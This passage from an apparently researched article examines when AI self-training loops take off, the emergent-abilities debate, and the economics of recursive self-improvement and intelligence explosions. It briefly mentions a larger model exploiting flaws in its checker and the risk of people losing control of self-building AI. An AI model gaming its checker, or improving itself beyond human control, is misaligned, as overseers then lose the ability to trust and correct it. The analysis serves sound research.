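On the puzzle world's fitted curve, a run with 6,400 groups of 16 attempts had a 10% chance of take-off at a success rate of 0.01%, and a 91% chance at 0.08%. For a solution with ten steps that all have to be right, those success rates correspond to getting each step right 40% and 49% of the time. With 30 steps, the figures are 74% and 79%. If the curve holds elsewhere, a modest, smooth improvement per step can therefore take a model from likely failure to likely success, and the longer the solution, the smaller the improvement needed.

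### The replies

Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already plotted three tasks with scores that give partial credit, and the jumps were still there. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as examples. The survey also criticises a formula for detecting jumps that divides the total gain by the typical gain from one model size to the next. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100, despite the obvious jump at the end.

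In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. On four difficult tests, including GSM8K, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to climb. The same threshold appeared on the two multiple-choice tests when they used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option.

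A second continuous measure, the squared error of the model's probabilities, was already improving before models reached the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a lower squared error doesn't always mean progress on the task. In their curves, scores also rise gradually after the threshold instead of jumping. The curves are good evidence that an ability can start at a particular point, but weaker evidence that it arrives all at once.

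Training itself can also be abrupt. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and found that the results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, much like the all-or-nothing runs in the puzzle world. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports discontinuities in continuous internal measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, which seems right, since all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the published jumps but not all of them.

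### The threshold belongs to the whole set-up

A single model can be above the threshold for one loop and below it for another. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters took part in several of the experiments already described:

| Signal and training problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, school and competition maths (tested on MATH) | 29.6% | 59.0% |
| Majority vote, MMLU-Pro | 39.5% | 10.9% |
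| Majority vote with gentler updates, MMLU-Pro | 39.5% | 45.3% |
| Majority vote, AIME 2025 | 0.8% | collapsed |

The statement that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't improve itself is therefore true or false depending on the signal, the problems and the update rule.

With a larger budget, most runs took off in a puzzle setting where none had before. Rewording the judging instructions also changed how accurately a Gemma model judged puzzle solutions.

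These influences don't simply add up. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that dividing scores by the group's standard deviation and strongly penalizing drift from the base model each raised the number of successful groups a run needs by about half. But a run that combined the two needed about as many as a run with neither. A threshold measured with one laboratory's recipe may therefore be a poor guide to another laboratory's.

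### What a small model's result implies

A failed trial on a small model is weak evidence that a self-improvement loop will fail on larger models if the small model was likely to fail either way. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the loop works on large models and that it works at no size, and then a trial on a small model fails. If a small model would fail 90% of the time even when the loop works on large ones, the failure lowers the probability that the loop works on large models from 50% to 47%. If a small model would fail only 30% of the time, the probability drops to 23%.

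The developer can check this by looking at why the trial failed. If almost no group contained a success, the trial is weak evidence about a model that succeeds more often. The same is true if the grader's J was zero or negative. If the model had plenty of successes and accurate verdicts but still didn't improve, something else is wrong, and a larger model may well have the same problem. This seems to be the case for the 3-billion-parameter model that got worse at Countdown despite a reliable checker.

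Measuring the underlying ability at several sizes is more informative than observing only the outcomes. In the invented family above, trials on the two smallest models would both end in decline, with no sign that larger models improve. But extrapolating from their J values of −0.10 and −0.05 would suggest that J reaches zero at 4 billion parameters. Real trends are less regular, though. For example, there was a dip for one Qwen-1.5 model in Song and colleagues' tests of self-grading.

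A plateau in a small model is somewhat better evidence about larger ones, but still weak. The gains from self-grading and from R-Zero both shrank sharply within two or three rounds at every size tested, which suggests that larger models might plateau too. However, the larger models in R-Zero started to decline later, and the plateau came partly from bad questions and labels, which a much better model might avoid for longer. Neither experiment tested models close to the largest commercial ones.

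Success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on a larger one. A larger model writes wrong answers that are harder to catch, and it may find a flaw in the checker that the small model could never trigger.

### What developers can measure beforehand

Researchers have proposed several quantities to replace trial and error. Most have predicted well only in settings close to the ones they came from.

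| Quantity | Where it predicted well | Outside that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successful groups | 400 runs with small puzzle models | Failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes |
| Pretraining loss | Test scores of models trained on the same text | A related loss misled developers choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning |
| Model collapse step | Gains of seven models on one competition | Untested |
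| Accuracy after picking the best of four attempts | One model's gain from sharpening | Untested |
| Starting accuracy of about 30% | Self-grading in one family of three sizes | Other loops improved much weaker models |

The count of successful groups has been tested most thoroughly. It predicted the results of the larger-budget runs almost exactly, but this wasn't an independent test, because the curve was fitted to all 400 runs that started from a base model, probably including those. In a stricter test, the curve was fitted to all recipes but one and then used to predict the one left out. This worked for recipes that lay between others in the fit, such as higher learning rates, but failed for recipes beyond them, including new model sizes, which a developer would care about most. Model size didn't detectably change the number of groups needed, but the fit couldn't have established that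 beforehand.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also looked at single decisions in OLMo-3, a public 7-billion-parameter model. Like the puzzle models, it switched tools less often after one failure when its habit was strong (74% of the time) than when it was weak (95%). It couldn't play whole games well enough for them to test the count itself.

Loss is a poor guide for choosing a starting point. *HaPRL* (2026), which studies a model that searches images, reports that versions with lower loss after fine-tuning on examples often got stuck repeating the same step. The developers instead chose the starting model by sampling attempts on 20 new prompts and checking, among other things, how often the model gave an answer and how often it ran too long. This check takes little compute, but it has a 12% chance of missing a fault that affects one prompt in ten.

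A check in the first few steps takes even less compute. *What Broke & Why* recommends deciding before the run to stop and change the task if the early steps produce no rewards and no groups with mixed results. Results from the puzzle world suggest how long to wait. If 35 successful groups are spread evenly over 200 steps, the chance of seeing none in the first 30 steps is about 0.5%. If only 10 are expected, the chance of seeing none is 22%.

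### Criticality and training data

A loop can improve a model without its gains growing from round to round. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team controlled k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While k was below 1, pulling the control rod out further made the neutron level rise and then settle. At k = 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

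The neutron level grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. For the neutrons released immediately, k was only 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 for those neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For a self-training loop, a comparable number is the gain in one round divided by the gain in the previous round. If this ratio stays constant at some k < 1, the total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − k. The ratio is 0.31 for I2D2, which gained 13 points and then 4, and 0.07 for the first two gains of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model. Both loops were well above their competence thresholds, but their ratios were far below the critical value of 1.

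The comparison with a nuclear pile is loose because a loop's ratio usually falls as the model uses up the easy improvements, whereas a pile's multiplication factor, k, doesn't depend on how many neutrons are present. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy and calls the returns on reinvested intelligence an open problem. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* adds that the comparison concerns how suddenly a pile becomes reactive, not how much more powerful nuclear weapons were than earlier explosives.

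Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI systems that improve themselves:

- If returns shrink quickly, progress fizzles. A system whose gain is the logarithm of its work gets about 14 units back from a million, and reinvesting those 14 adds almost nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, as new technologies have sped up the world economy.
- If k is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly, there is an explosion.

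In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, claimed in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to produce training data for its successor, o3. When o1 solves a problem after several dead ends, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution.

This resembles STaR with a much longer search, and it also needs some way to tell which sessions ended in the right answer. The comment is an outsider's reading of OpenAI's plans, not a measurement. The single improvement from o1 to o3 also couldn't show whether the gains were growing, because that requires comparing at least two successive gains.

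### Loops that run through AI research

AI systems can also speed up their own development by doing research, such as writing code and running experiments. This research improves the next model through better training methods, whether or not that model trains on its predecessor's answers. Writers often call this *recursive self-improvement*, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work.

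Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask the narrower question of whether AI could make progress accelerate while human labour and computing power stay fixed. They multiply three quantities and conclude that it could if the product exceeds 1.

1. Growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms divided by growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
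2. The rise in capability from better algorithms. Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The estimate is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
3. The rise in research productivity from one extra point on the index.

The third quantity must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic, which makes both, reported that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product is 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

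Two researchers wrote a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine whether to expect capabilities to accelerate, though the note doesn't give METR's official view. They call their calculation rough, and small changes can reverse its result. The fourfold productivity gain is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. But if the whole gain had come over the last eight points, the product would be about 1.1. The first quantity is also uncertain, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing twice as fast as assumed, the required productivity gain doubles to about 31% per point.

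Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build itself could bring great benefits but might also increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figures, including an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer merges per day. In a test of research decisions, a Claude model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. These figures show that AI contributes more to research than before, but not that each improvement leads to a larger one.

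*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) discusses the common criticism that AI agents working alone have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the agents' contribution could quickly run into diminishing returns.

Self-training loops are relevant to this larger loop because Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data as one of the bottlenecks. They suggest that AI systems could help design future reinforcement learning tasks. They expect any acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, where self-training loops also have reliable checkers.

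A product above 1 might not last, either. Suppose two processes each take half of the computation in a training run, and AI research improves only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computation, the run can become at most twice as efficient, and further progress depends on improving the other one.
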